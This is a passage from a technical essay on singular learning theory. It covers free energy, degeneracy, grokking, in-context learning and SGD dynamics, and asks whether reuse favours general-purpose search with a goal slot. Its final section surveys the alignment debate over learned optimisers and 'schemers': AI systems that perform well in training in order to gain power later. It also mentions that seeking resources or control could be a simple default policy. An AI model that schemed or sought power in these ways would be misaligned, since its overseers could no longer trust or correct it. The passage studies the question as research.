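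Chance also matters when two solutions compute different functions, because L is the loss on a particular training set. If the difference between their losses on each example has a standard deviation of 0.1, chance shifts the difference in nL by about 100 at n = 10⁶, even if their expected losses are equal. This shift affects the free energy as much as a λ difference of about 7.

### The number of alternative solutions

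The formula gives the free energy of one basin, but a network may be able to solve a task in many separate ways. If M basins have the same loss, λ and constant, their total posterior weight is M times that of one basin, so their joint free energy is lower by log M. This reduction can offset a difference in λ of log M / log n.

| Number of alternatives | Reduction in free energy | λ offset at n = 10⁶ | λ offset at n = 10⁹ |
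|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 46 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 693 | 50 | 33 |

This could favour collections of heuristics. Suppose a network uses a separate heuristic for each of 1,000 kinds of situation, and each heuristic has two equally good versions. The collection then has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions. If a general procedure has only one version, the collection can take up more of parameter space at n = 10⁶ even if its λ is almost 50 higher.

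However, the heuristics also have to be specified. Each effective parameter adds ½ log n to the free energy, and cancelling that takes √n times as many alternatives. At n = 10⁶, that is a thousand alternatives per effective parameter, so a choice between two versions of a heuristic offsets only a tenth of what one parameter adds. If each of the 1,000 heuristics needs just one effective parameter, the collection's λ is 500, and the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of versions offset only a tenth of the resulting 500 log n.

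The alternatives also have to be almost equally accurate. At n = 10⁶, increasing a combination's average loss by 0.0001 reduces its weight by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. More data therefore leaves fewer alternatives that matter, and makes each doubling of their number equivalent to a smaller change in λ. Heuristics therefore benefit most from being numerous when data are scarce.

General solutions can have many versions too. Levine notes that networks trained on the multiplication tables of groups learn different mathematical components from one random start to the next. Addition modulo 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, so a network that needs any five of them has about 3.8 million choices, enough to offset a difference of 1.1 in λ at n = 10⁶.

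Reordering hidden units also produces alternatives. A layer of 100 units that all do different things has 100!, or about 10¹⁵⁸, orderings. If only 20 units are in use, there are about 10³⁹, because exchanging two idle units gives the same region. In the earlier example of five tasks that share a 20-unit subroutine, separate copies would use all 100 units and increase λ by 560 if idle units add nothing to it. The additional orderings offset only about 20 of that increase at n = 10⁶.

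The number of ways a real network can assemble its heuristics is unknown, but the calculation shows that it would have to grow very quickly with the number of effective parameters to reverse a large difference in λ.

### A general solution that appears and then fades

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied an example of the third case in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Each sequence contained 16 pairs of an input x, a list of eight numbers, and an output y, a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight weights defined the task. The transformers had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

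Two methods work well. Ridge regression estimates the task from the pairs alone, so it also works on tasks the model has never seen. The specialised method stores all the training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs so far. No other method has a lower expected error on the training tasks.

The researchers varied task diversity, the number of different tasks in training. With more tasks, the stored tasks cover the range of possible tasks more densely, so the specialised method's predictions approach those of ridge regression and its advantage in loss shrinks. The method also has to store more, and if every stored number took one effective parameter, each additional task would add 4 to its λ.

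With very few tasks, the transformers went directly to the specialised method. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so their error on new tasks fell and then rose. With 182 or 256 tasks they ended between the two methods, and with 362 or more they approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

Carroll and colleagues explain this pattern with the free energy. When there are few tasks, the specialised method should have both lower loss and lower λ. At intermediate diversity its λ should be higher, so ridge regression has the lower free energy for a while. At high diversity, training should end before the specialised method's free energy becomes lower.

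Their estimates partly support this explanation. The estimated λ of networks that used the specialised method rose with the number of tasks, and it passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where the temporary general solution began to appear. However, it levelled off above 32 tasks, although a network that stores 128 tasks has four times as many to store as one that stores 32. Carroll and colleagues suspect that the trained networks only partly implement the specialised method.

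The stability of ridge regression at high diversity is harder to explain. With any finite number of tasks, the specialised method still has slightly lower loss, so the formula predicts that it will eventually replace ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the networks may have had too little capacity or training, or that gradient training may differ from Bayesian learning, but they reach no firm conclusion. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that the time to memorise diverges as the number of tasks approaches about 7,000, growing as the inverse square of the distance from that number. Going from 3,500 to 6,300 tasks would therefore multiply the time by 25. The paper hypothesises that above about 7,000 tasks the general solution lasts indefinitely.

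Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned the tradeoff into a quantitative model. They studied linear regression, a classification task, and a task in which the model sees balls drawn from an urn and has to estimate the proportions of each type. After t training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ t^(1−α) ΔL − C

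Here ΔL is the memorising method's advantage in loss, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. The researchers estimated complexity by compressing the code and data each method needs, then raised the result to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the transformers' predictions. Across 72 configurations, the model explained an average of 97% of the variance in linear regression, and its average agreement with the transformers in classification was 0.92.

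The model implies that the switch to memorising happens at

t* = (C/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling C/ΔL would quadruple the time. As diversity rises, C grows and ΔL shrinks, so a general solution can persist through any practical training run without being permanent. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw transformers drift slowly towards memorising even at high diversity. Wider networks memorised more readily and had a smaller fitted penalty, so the penalty on a method depends on the architecture as well as the method.

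This model resembles the free energy formula, but its evidence from the data grows more slowly than the amount of data, and its penalty C is fixed instead of growing with log n. The model's accuracy therefore supports a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but not the use of λ to measure complexity. Compressed length and λ can rank solutions differently, as in the example of the recursive procedure and the lookup table. Wurgaft and colleagues call their link between compressed length and how complex a solution is for a transformer a crucial limitation, and suggest measures based on effective parameters as an improvement.

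A rival explanation does not depend on this tradeoff. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), keeping only the low-degree terms of the memorising solution gives approximately the general solution. A network that is still learning to memorise would then pass close to the general solution because it has not yet fully fitted the data. This explanation predicts the same order of events, so the temporary appearance of a general solution is not enough to show that degeneracy caused it.

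### A heuristic that comes before a goal

The second case, in which the better solution has the higher λ, occurs in a simple reinforcement learning task. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the free energy formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces loss. The theorem requires that no possible sequence of events earns more than an optimal policy's expected reward from the same start. This condition holds in deterministic environments that the network can solve perfectly.

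In their experiment, a simulated mouse searches for cheese on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. For the main estimates of λ, the cheese was always in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes, and could be anywhere in the rest. Training usually went through three stages:

| Behaviour | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 |
| Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
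| Goes directly to the cheese | 329 |

The averages come from 25 networks. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimate of λ rose, as the theory predicts for a learner that accepts more complexity for better results. The corner rule can therefore be favored when experience is limited, even though seeking the cheese earns more reward. Elliott and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks trained with the cheese always in the corner learned to go to the corner, and continued to do so when the cheese was elsewhere.

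Here the more general behaviour has the higher λ, but this does not refute the argument from reuse, because the experiment compares an accurate policy with a single crude rule. The argument is about one shared procedure versus many specialised ones that perform equally well, such as a separate set of routes for every position of the cheese.

### Grokking as a choice between basins

Grokking reverses the order seen in linear regression. A network first memorises its training data, performs poorly on new examples for a long time, and then abruptly generalises. Since the memorising and generalising solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, their nL terms are nearly equal, and the posterior should favour the solution with the lower λ. *Patterning* (2026) describes this preference among solutions of equal loss as internal model selection.

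Estimates of λ for addition modulo p go back to a 2023 hackathon project, in which λ rose in proportion to p in networks that generalised, but roughly as p² in networks that had to memorise a random table. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) derives the same change from p² to p, but uses the number of non-zero weights in place of λ, which the paper acknowledges may be a loose substitute.

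Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, followed λ during training in networks whose hidden units square their inputs. They averaged 100 runs with p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. While accuracy on the training data stayed almost constant, the estimate of λ, computed only from training data, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed. The total curvature of the loss also peaked before the transition, but it rose again afterwards while λ continued to fall, so the two were not measures of the same thing.

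Their exact formulas give the account weaker support. With K hidden units, the memorising solution has a λ between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, while a typical generalising solution has a λ of ½K(3p − 1). For the network in the experiment, the memorising range is about 2,800 to 27,100 and the generalising value is about 80,900, but the account requires the generalising solution to have the lower λ.

Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may behave as if it had fewer distinct hidden units, which would lower its λ. The predicted λ for generalising falls below the top of the memorising range with 343 effective units or fewer, and below the whole range with 35 or fewer. Yet their final estimates rose in proportion to the network's width, and they infer that a wide network is more than a small one with redundant units added. The formulas also count different parameters, because the memorising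 formula holds the first layer fixed. Changing the sampler's settings altered the estimates by orders of magnitude, so the fall in λ under constant settings is better evidence than any match with a predicted value.

Even if the generalising solution has the lower λ, the formula doesn't explain why networks memorise first. With equal training loss, a Bayesian learner should prefer the generalising solution throughout, unless the omitted constants favour memorising. The dataset is also fixed during grokking, so growth in n cannot cause a crossover. Cullen and colleagues therefore use λ to explain which basin the posterior favours, and leave the timing of the transition to be explained by training dynamics.

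Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the change in free energy could also predict the timing of transitions. Of 500 small networks trained on 40% of the sums modulo 53, 168 grokked. The change in free energy was only weakly related to how long the transition took. In a second test, with 60 toy models of superposition, whether the relation was positive or negative depended on the method used to identify transitions.

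## Whether gradient training favours degenerate solutions

The free energy formula describes where a Bayesian posterior concentrates, but developers train large networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than by sampling from a posterior. SGD starts from one random setting of the parameters and takes a limited number of downhill steps, each computed from a small batch of examples. Elliott and colleagues describe the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and only conjecturally related to training by SGD.

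### What has to hold

The usual argument linking stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to the Bayesian posterior treats the random choice of examples as noise added to each step. If this noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction, then after unlimited time the probability of finding the parameters at θ would be proportional to e^(−C(θ)/T). Here C is the loss summed over the training set, plus any penalty on the weights, and the temperature T measures the strength of the noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) notes that this distribution is the posterior only if T = 1. According to Cullen and colleagues, SGD approximates such a process if the steps are small, the batches are much smaller than the dataset, and the noise changes slowly as the parameters change. T rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. If every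 batch contains the whole dataset, T is zero and training only moves downhill.

A temperature other than 1 only slightly weakens the argument for degeneracy. Dividing C by T has the same effect as having n/T examples, so a region's free energy becomes nL/T + λ log(n/T), and at equal loss the solution with lower λ is still favoured. In the earlier example where the general solution became favoured at 670,000 examples, a temperature of 10 would raise that threshold to 6.7 million.

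A more serious problem is that training may be too short to move between solutions. Suppose every path between two solutions passes through parameter settings whose average loss is 0.0001 higher. With a million examples and T = 1, the summed loss has to rise by 100, and the typical waiting time for noise to produce that rise is roughly proportional to e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Even an ideal Bayesian sampler that moved in small steps would stay near the solution it found first. The Bayesian preference therefore carries over to training only if training can reach both solutions, or move between them, in the steps available.

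### Trained networks compared with random ones

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared SGD with Bayesian sampling. For each of several two-class tasks, they trained between ten thousand and a million networks, stopping each as soon as it fitted the training data perfectly, and counted how often each set of predicted test labels occurred. They then estimated the Bayesian probability of each set, meaning how often random networks that fit the training data would produce it. The two probabilities correlated closely, even though the Bayesian ones ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The agreement also held for Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts its step size to each parameter. Smaller differences remained, which depended on the optimiser, batch size and learning rate.

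This is good evidence that gradient training and random sampling favour similar functions, at least in wide networks. The Bayesian estimates use Gaussian processes, which describe networks of infinite width. But the experiment compares only outputs. A network with one shared routine and a network with five copies of it count as the same function if they give the same labels, so the experiment cannot show which of them training is more likely to produce.

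Later tests gave conflicting results. Random sampling generalised worse than SGD when there were at most 32 training examples, but about as well or better in many tests with larger datasets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) tested dataset sizes in between. Each weight in its networks was +1 or −1, so volume is the number of weight settings. To estimate how many settings fit the training data perfectly, and how many of those reach each test accuracy, it used a random walk that steers away from accuracies it has already visited often. The table averages the results over three architectures and two image datasets.

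| Training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.1% | 57.8% | 26.8 |
| 300 | 65.2% | 78.8% | 13.6 |
| 600 | 71.0% | 81.7% | 10.7 |

Volume explains more of the result as the amount of data grows, but a sizeable gap remains at 600 images. Batch noise does not seem to cause this gap. The table uses full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise and had higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. The weights cannot vary continuously, so the experiment measures volume but gives no information about λ.

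Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, where a product of matrices has to reproduce a target matrix from partial information. It proves that typical low-loss solutions generalise well when the product has many factors relative to their width, but not when the factors are wide relative to their number, in which case gradient descent is needed to find solutions that generalise.

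### How noise can pull towards degenerate regions

Noise can favour degeneracy even when the loss is already zero. For example, if the loss is u²v⁴ and training starts at u = 0 with v away from zero, noise keeps displacing u, and each displacement raises the loss in proportion to v⁴. The gradient therefore pushes v towards zero on average. Since λ is 1/2 along the starting line and 1/4 along the line v = 0, this moves the parameters towards the more degenerate set.

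*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) extends this to any non-negative analytic loss. In the example, the average push on v is −2/v, whose size grows without limit as v approaches zero, and once the parameters reach the line v = 0 they stay on it. In general, the candidate limit process moves through sets of decreasing λ and ends in the most degenerate one it can reach from its starting point along a continuous path of zero-loss settings, unaffected by more degenerate solutions elsewhere.

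Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to this limit. Larsson also assumes that the noise is equal in all directions, which SGD's is not, and that the loss is analytic, which excludes ReLU networks. When a network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so SGD's batch noise disappears, whereas Larsson's noise never does.

*Almost Bayesian* instead models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which low-loss regions are the pores. Its theory predicts that SGD settles into a version of the posterior weighted towards accessible regions. In small networks trained on a two-class toy dataset, SGD solutions concentrated at lower estimates of λ. After a correction for accessibility, their distribution over clusters almost matched that of samples from the posterior. However, the correction depends on a length scale the researchers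 chose by comparing the theory with the observed SGD distribution, so the match is partly a result of fitting.

Their results for larger models are a weaker test of λ than they appear to be. In the theory, the distance the weights have moved grows as t^(d/(2λ)), where d measures how fast training spreads and is at most λ. But they calculate d from the measured exponent and λ, so d ≤ λ holds whenever the exponent is at most 1/2, the value for ordinary random motion, regardless of λ. The theory also assumes that training settles into an approximate steady state, and it does not cover Adam.

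### Weight decay and small norms

Weight decay pushes weights that do not affect the loss towards zero, so it shrinks both the incoming and outgoing weights of an idle unit. This moves the unit to the point where its two zero-loss sets cross, which is its most degenerate setting. Weight decay can therefore lead a network towards lower λ.

Weight decay does not favour degenerate solutions in general. In the earlier example of two weights whose product has to be 1, it favours smaller weights even though λ is the same for every solution. In its simplest form, weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, which changes how much the volume in each region counts but not the exponent. Musat adds that large models usually use a form of weight decay that does not correspond to a Gaussian prior.

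Weight decay directly favours reuse. Suppose five outputs each need the same ReLU feature of one input, with total strength 1. Using a separate unit for each output gives a sum of squared weights of at least 5 × 2 = 10. A single shared unit with incoming weight c and five outgoing weights of 1/c gives c² + 5/c², which can be as low as 2√5, or about 4.5. This advantage comes from sharing the feature across outputs, not from using fewer units, because splitting the shared unit into ten copies and dividing all their weights by √10 leaves both the function and the sum of squares unchanged.

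In the comments on johnswentworth's post, Vendrov said the standard explanation for why large networks generalise is that they have low weight norm, rather than short description length. Bushnaq replied that he had mathematics hinting that the two might be "equivalent-ish". His sketch starts from the link that McDougall and colleagues describe between independent features and basin breadth. Bushnaq added that networks that pass less information between their parts tend to have fewer independent features, and that a penalty on the weights discourages passing information. He said he had not formalised this addition, and no later work appears to have completed his argument.

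Musat proves a precise version of a similar statement in a different way. For looped transformers with weights on a fixed grid, the theorem also implies that minimising loss plus a weight penalty compresses the data almost as well as choosing the best short program, if the strength of the penalty suits the complexity of the task. The proof needs the grid to prevent a network from splitting one weight into many tiny ones. Musat does not claim that training finds the best weights, and the result does not extend easily to random weights. If we draw the weights of ever larger looped networks independently from one distribution, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produces any output.

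### Two criticisms of basins as predictors

The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not* the *thermodynamic theory* questions whether λ governs even Bayesian learning at realistic sizes. Its author accepts that singular learning theory is exact for a fixed network with enough data, but argues that the amount needed may be exponential in the number of parameters.

The main example is modular addition with squared error. A mean-field calculation, which treats a layer as a large population of neurons, predicts the free energy, and experiments with noisy training confirm the prediction. To a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are a random draw from one fixed distribution, and the errors of individual neurons average out. The free energy is then a fixed amount per neuron, given by an integral over that distribution. It is not determined by the basin around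 any particular solution, so comparing the λ of different basins leaves out the main term.

The second example is the factorisation of a weight matrix into two smaller ones. The theory predicts a lower λ if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero. In trained networks, most of them instead fall off gradually, with the i-th largest roughly proportional to i^(−α) and α between 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.4, the 500th and 501st differ by less than 0.1%, so any division into "zero" and "non-zero" is arbitrary. According to the post, no such division gives the right free energy. The curvatures that Ji and colleagues measured in Pythia-1B also had no gap. The author still values estimates of λ as thermodynamic measurements, but thinks they often describe something other than a singularity.

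*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* argues that there is little reason to study basin breadth separately, because the output gradients that make up the main term of the Hessian also define the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool for analysing generalisation. A commenter replied that λ captures what second derivatives miss, as with w⁴, and that its asymptotic behaviour already appears at about 200 data points. The second claim cannot be true in general, because the shallow quadratic in the first section kept the larger basin up to a hundred million data points.

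Flatness also depends on how one measures it. *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (2021) found that training with Adam could break the correlation between flatness and generalisation, and noted that rescaling weights changes many flatness measures without changing the function. The second problem does not affect λ, because rescaling leaves it unchanged.

### Basins in large language models

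In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026), Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) shifted the weights of models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured how their scores changed on tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. Along random directions, scores stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. Along the most damaging direction the researchers could find, scores collapsed almost at once. Directions taken from fine-tuning had an effect between these two. The flat region was larger in larger models and widened during training, which the researchers link to gradient noise.

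The basin's floor is flat partly because each answer is scored as right or wrong, so a model can become less confident without its score falling. The landscape became smooth when the researchers scored likelihoods instead. Adding random noise to the weights during training considerably widened the basin of a 127-million-parameter GPT-2, which shows that ordinary training had not found the widest basin available.

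None of these measurements gives λ. Suppose two networks have quadratic losses. Network A has ten constrained directions, each with curvature 1, and network B has a thousand, each with curvature 0.01. All other directions in both networks are free.

| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in loss from random noise of size σ in each weight | 5σ² | 5σ² |
| Rise from the worst move of length r | 0.5r² | 0.005r² |
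| λ | 5 | 500 |

Random noise cannot distinguish the networks, and the worst-case test favours B, whose λ is a hundred times higher.

### Solutions that training can reach step by step

SGD follows the slope at its current position, and *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* argues that this counts against the idea that training finds the simplest or broadest solution. A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a mechanism needs k parts, so its output is the input times the product of k weights, and the target is the input itself. Every solution has λ = 1/2, whatever k is. But the slope for each weight is proportional to the product of the others, which is tiny at the start. If all weights begin at 0.01 and a mechanism with one part takes about 1 unit of time to learn, two parts take about 5, three about 100 and four about 5,000.

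If a network contains both a one-part and a three-part mechanism for the same job, the one-part mechanism removes the error before the three-part mechanism has begun to grow. The gradient then vanishes for both, so the three-part mechanism stays at about a millionth of its required strength.

Gradient training can work for or against reuse. A shared routine with several parts is slow to form if each task already has a quick heuristic. But once one task has built the routine, a second task may need to learn only a single routing weight, which has a large gradient from the start. Learning a separate three-part copy would take about a hundred times as long.

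The Bayesian comparison can therefore be irrelevant when only one of two solutions is easy to reach. If a shared routine has the same loss as a set of heuristics but a λ lower by 200, the posterior at a million examples favours the routine by about 10¹²⁰⁰ to 1, ignoring constant factors. Even so, a network that has already learned the heuristics switches to the routine only if a path of nearly constant loss connects the two and something, such as noise or weight decay, moves the network along it.

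## Does reuse imply a general-purpose search with a goal slot?

Whether training favours shared routines is a separate question from which routine a network would share. Some alignment researchers expect a general-purpose search, a process that takes a goal from a broad class and returns a plan to achieve it. They also expect the network to keep the goal in a distinct place, a goal slot, so that changing the slot's content would redirect the same search. The alternative is task-specific circuitry, a collection of learned heuristics that each handle a narrow range of inputs.

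### From compression to goal slots

The argument began with program length. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They argue that training tends to favour compact policies, and that a search is a compact form of a complex policy because it encodes only how to find good actions. In their example, a network has to solve one long maze. A procedure for solving any maze is shorter than a list of every turn in this one, so a training process that favours short programs might produce the general procedure from a single maze.

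In a 2022 post, John Wentworth restated this in terms of free parameters and parameter volume. He added that a system facing varied problems needs to be general, and that compactness then favours a few general pieces over many specialised ones, provided the architecture can express the general pieces.

Singular learning theory entered the debate in 2024, in a dispute over a counting argument. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) had examined the argument that training is likely to produce schemers, AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later, because so many different goals would lead a system to do this. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise. They cited an experiment in which a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100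 million possible pairs of numbers, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets most of the other sums wrong.

Wentworth commented that this refuted a common but mediocre version of the counting argument, and that a better version relies on compression or singular learning theory. Functions that overfit far outnumber functions that generalise, and the standard explanation for why networks still generalise is that each generalising function fills much more of parameter space. Wentworth held that general-purpose search with goal slots should appear for the same reason.

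Belrose called the compression argument confused. She asked for a rigorous definition of search and a reason to think search would be compressive in the sense that matters for neural networks. She suspected that training is biased either away from search or only towards harmless kinds of it. Wentworth conceded that nobody understands search or the biases of neural networks well enough to make a formal compression argument. He also doubted, with low confidence, that internal general-purpose search is compressive in current architectures, and expected most of the danger to come from future architectures that differ in important ways. But he did not think the lack of a formal definition showed that the idea was confused, since every science was once at that stage.

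Another commenter then asked whether singular learning theory supports general-purpose search at all, and how it supports goal slots. Nobody in the thread answered. Daniel Murfet had similarly asked, under johnswentworth's post, whether any general principle of Bayesian statistics makes general-purpose search algorithms dominate the posterior. Nobody answered him either.

### What the argument has to assume

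Since nobody has written the argument out formally, its premises have to be reconstructed. It seems to need six:

1. Training sets many different tasks or goals.
2. Reusing a routine across them lowers λ.
3. General-purpose search is the routine whose reuse saves the most.
4. The network stores the goal separately from the search.
5. The search achieves about the same loss as its rivals.
6. Gradient training favours the solution with the lower λ.

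Reuse lowers λ only if it saves more than routing and idle units add, as the section on reuse showed. The other premises need separate examination, and a weaker conclusion can hold even if some are false. For example, a network might share heuristics across tasks without containing a search.

### How varied the tasks have to be

Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of why variety should matter. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the space of policies still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits whenever it runs, and it divides the rest among N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. The total for each situation is

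(P − f(x))/N + x

and training picks the x that makes this largest. Their paper leaves f open, so suppose that f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With one situation, the best x is 1/2, which amounts to no search. With 100 situations, the best x is 50. Building the search takes 2,500 bits, and each situation gets 75 bits of tuning and 50 of search, a total of 125 instead of the 100 it would get from tuning alone. With 200 situations, training does best by spending everything on the search, which doubles the total from 50 to 100.

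The model assumes that no two situations can share any part of a policy, so it leaves out the main alternative to search. If the 200 situations fell into ten families, each served by one policy, N would effectively be 10. The best x would then be 5, and the search would raise the total from 1,000 to only 1,002.5. Variety therefore favours search in this model only if the situations have little in common apart from the search itself. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on many questionable simplifications. Its bits measure how much work training has to do, which is not the same as λ.

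In the single-maze example, program length can favour a maze solver, but λ cannot if the network gives the path as T numbers, one for each turn, and each output has its own bias. With only one maze in the training data, the biases can correct for any change in the other weights. We can therefore use the T outputs as coordinates in place of the biases, and the behavioural loss becomes a sum of T squares. This gives λ = T/2 for every solution, whether the network has memorised the turns or searches for them.

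### What makes search reusable

The premise about search depends on what "search" means. In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov uses the word for processes that evaluate many candidates and return the best. Wentworth's definition is behavioural and covers any process that can solve problems from a broad class. Vendrov objected that this would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without considering candidates, and another commenter objected that it would include lookup tables. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. Even so, a large enough library of heuristics could meet a behavioural definition. To compare the λ of a search with that of a library, we need a definition that refers to the network's internal structure.

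Wentworth gives two reasons to expect such a structure, one of which is recursion. A route planner searching for a way from Los Angeles to Seattle can first search for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento, which is the same kind of problem with a different destination. The planner can call itself on this smaller problem only if it accepts destinations other than Seattle. A retargetable search would therefore help even a system with a single final goal.

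The other reason is that search can use heuristics that do not depend on the goal. Efficient planners need heuristics, and if every goal needed its own, a general planner would save little work. But a planner can produce heuristics for many problems by dropping some of the constraints, solving the easier problem, and using the answer as a guide. In a maze, ignoring the walls turns the shortest path into a straight line, so the planner can use the straight-line distance to the exit to decide where to look first. Wentworth argues that the most important constraints, such as time, money and the laws of physics, come from the environment and stay the same when the goal changes. For example, someone with a crowded calendar should look for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the shops.

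However, this second reason also supports the library of heuristics. If the same rules work for many goals, a network can store them once and apply them directly across tasks, without planning or search. Elliott and colleagues discuss the example of gaining resources or control, which may be useful in so many environments that doing so by default is simpler than having a tailored policy for each one. The posterior could then give this default more weight than the best policy, even if the default earned less reward.

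Vendrov's main objection is that a search uses computing resources that a network could otherwise use to run a better policy directly. Human programmers look for short programs, and with unlimited computing power the shortest is often a search. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size. Vendrov's example has 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If a network of this size compared all plans of ten moves, with four options per move, it would have fewer than 5,000 operations for each of about a million plans.

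Wentworth replied that people and good algorithms rarely search by listing complete plans. If the planner in this example knew which position to aim for after five moves, it could solve two five-move problems and consider only 2,048 plans. Vendrov accepted that general methods of generating heuristics were a strong argument, and said the post had moved him substantially towards expecting algorithms like A*, a standard route-finding method that tries the most promising partial routes first. He had already made an exception for tasks such as randomised mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit. But he thought recursion would favour search only in recurrent networks.

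*Searching for Search*, a 2022 post, argues that a search that is short as a program can take many parameters in a transformer, because the transformer needs a separate copy of any routine it uses at several depths, such as one that evaluates positions. Writing out the reasoning avoids this. Wentworth accepts that language models have some externalised general-purpose search of this kind, because they can imitate people thinking aloud.

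λ does not measure running time, so the computing objection affects the comparison indirectly. The extra copies raise the search's λ, and if the network has to cut the search short, the worse plans raise the network's loss.

### An illustrative comparison of costs

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers here are invented to illustrate how the premises combine. Suppose a network has to pursue G different goals equally well and could use one of three designs. Separate policies take 200 effective parameters per goal. A shared library of heuristics takes 1,500, plus 60 per goal to select and adjust the rules. A general-purpose search takes 3,000, plus 10 per goal to specify each one.

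| Goals | Separate policies | Shared library | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,560 | 3,010 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 3,100 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 2,700 | 3,200 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 7,500 | 4,000 |

Separate policies are the most efficient option for up to 10 goals, and the library is the most efficient for 11 to 29. The library and the search are equally efficient at 30, and the search is the most efficient above that. With these numbers, reuse becomes worthwhile at far fewer goals than search does. A network with 20 goals would share most of its computation, but a planner would not make it more efficient.

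The point at which search becomes cheapest depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Changed assumption | Search is cheapest above |
|---|---|
| None | 30 goals |
| The search routine takes 1,500 instead of 3,000 | 7 goals |
| The search also needs the library's 1,500 | 60 goals |
| The search needs 40 per goal instead of 10 | 75 goals |
| The network needs three copies of the search routine | 150 goals |
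| The library needs 15 per goal instead of 60 | 300 goals |
| The search needs 60 or more per goal | Never |

The 300-goal row represents Wentworth's own point that heuristics hardly depend on the goal. If so, each new goal adds little to the library, and it takes many more goals before search has the advantage. Search is favoured only if heuristics are general enough for one planner to use across goals but of little use without a planner to combine them. That may be true of problems with long chains of dependent steps, but it does not follow from goal-independence alone.

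Views also conflict on how much complexity each goal adds to a search. *Scheming AIs* suggests that once a model has a detailed picture of the world, optimising for one particular goal may add extremely little complexity, because the goal can refer to a concept the model already has. Another critic told Wentworth that the heuristics used by A* are highly specific to the setting and the goal, and would have to be even more specific in a powerful system. If so, each new goal brings its own heuristics and adds a lot of complexity.

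The mouse-and-cheese experiment gives a rough idea of how many effective parameters a network can use to read a goal. The average estimate rose by about 600 between the first stage, in which the mouse ignored the cheese's location, and the last. That is about five for each of the 121 squares where the cheese could be, but this ratio would not carry over to a larger grid, because one rule for comparing positions can serve every square. Finding a visible object on an open grid requires only that comparison, not a search.

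*Orthogonality is expensive*, by Beren Millidge, describes the same tradeoff without λ. In a fully separated design, the world model, the planner and the goal can each be replaced without changing the others. Such a system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal needs it, and it cannot take shortcuts that work for only one goal. Training a policy directly for a few tasks avoids both problems but makes the system less flexible. Millidge concludes that full separation is one end of a range of designs, and that a system's place in that range depends on its constraints.

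Belrose and Pope cite Millidge and add that training a whole network for a task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained, reusable modules. Wentworth answers that a system trained as a whole can still end up modular, as living things did through evolution. Both can be right, because how well a training method works does not determine whether the network it produces is modular.

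### Accuracy and training

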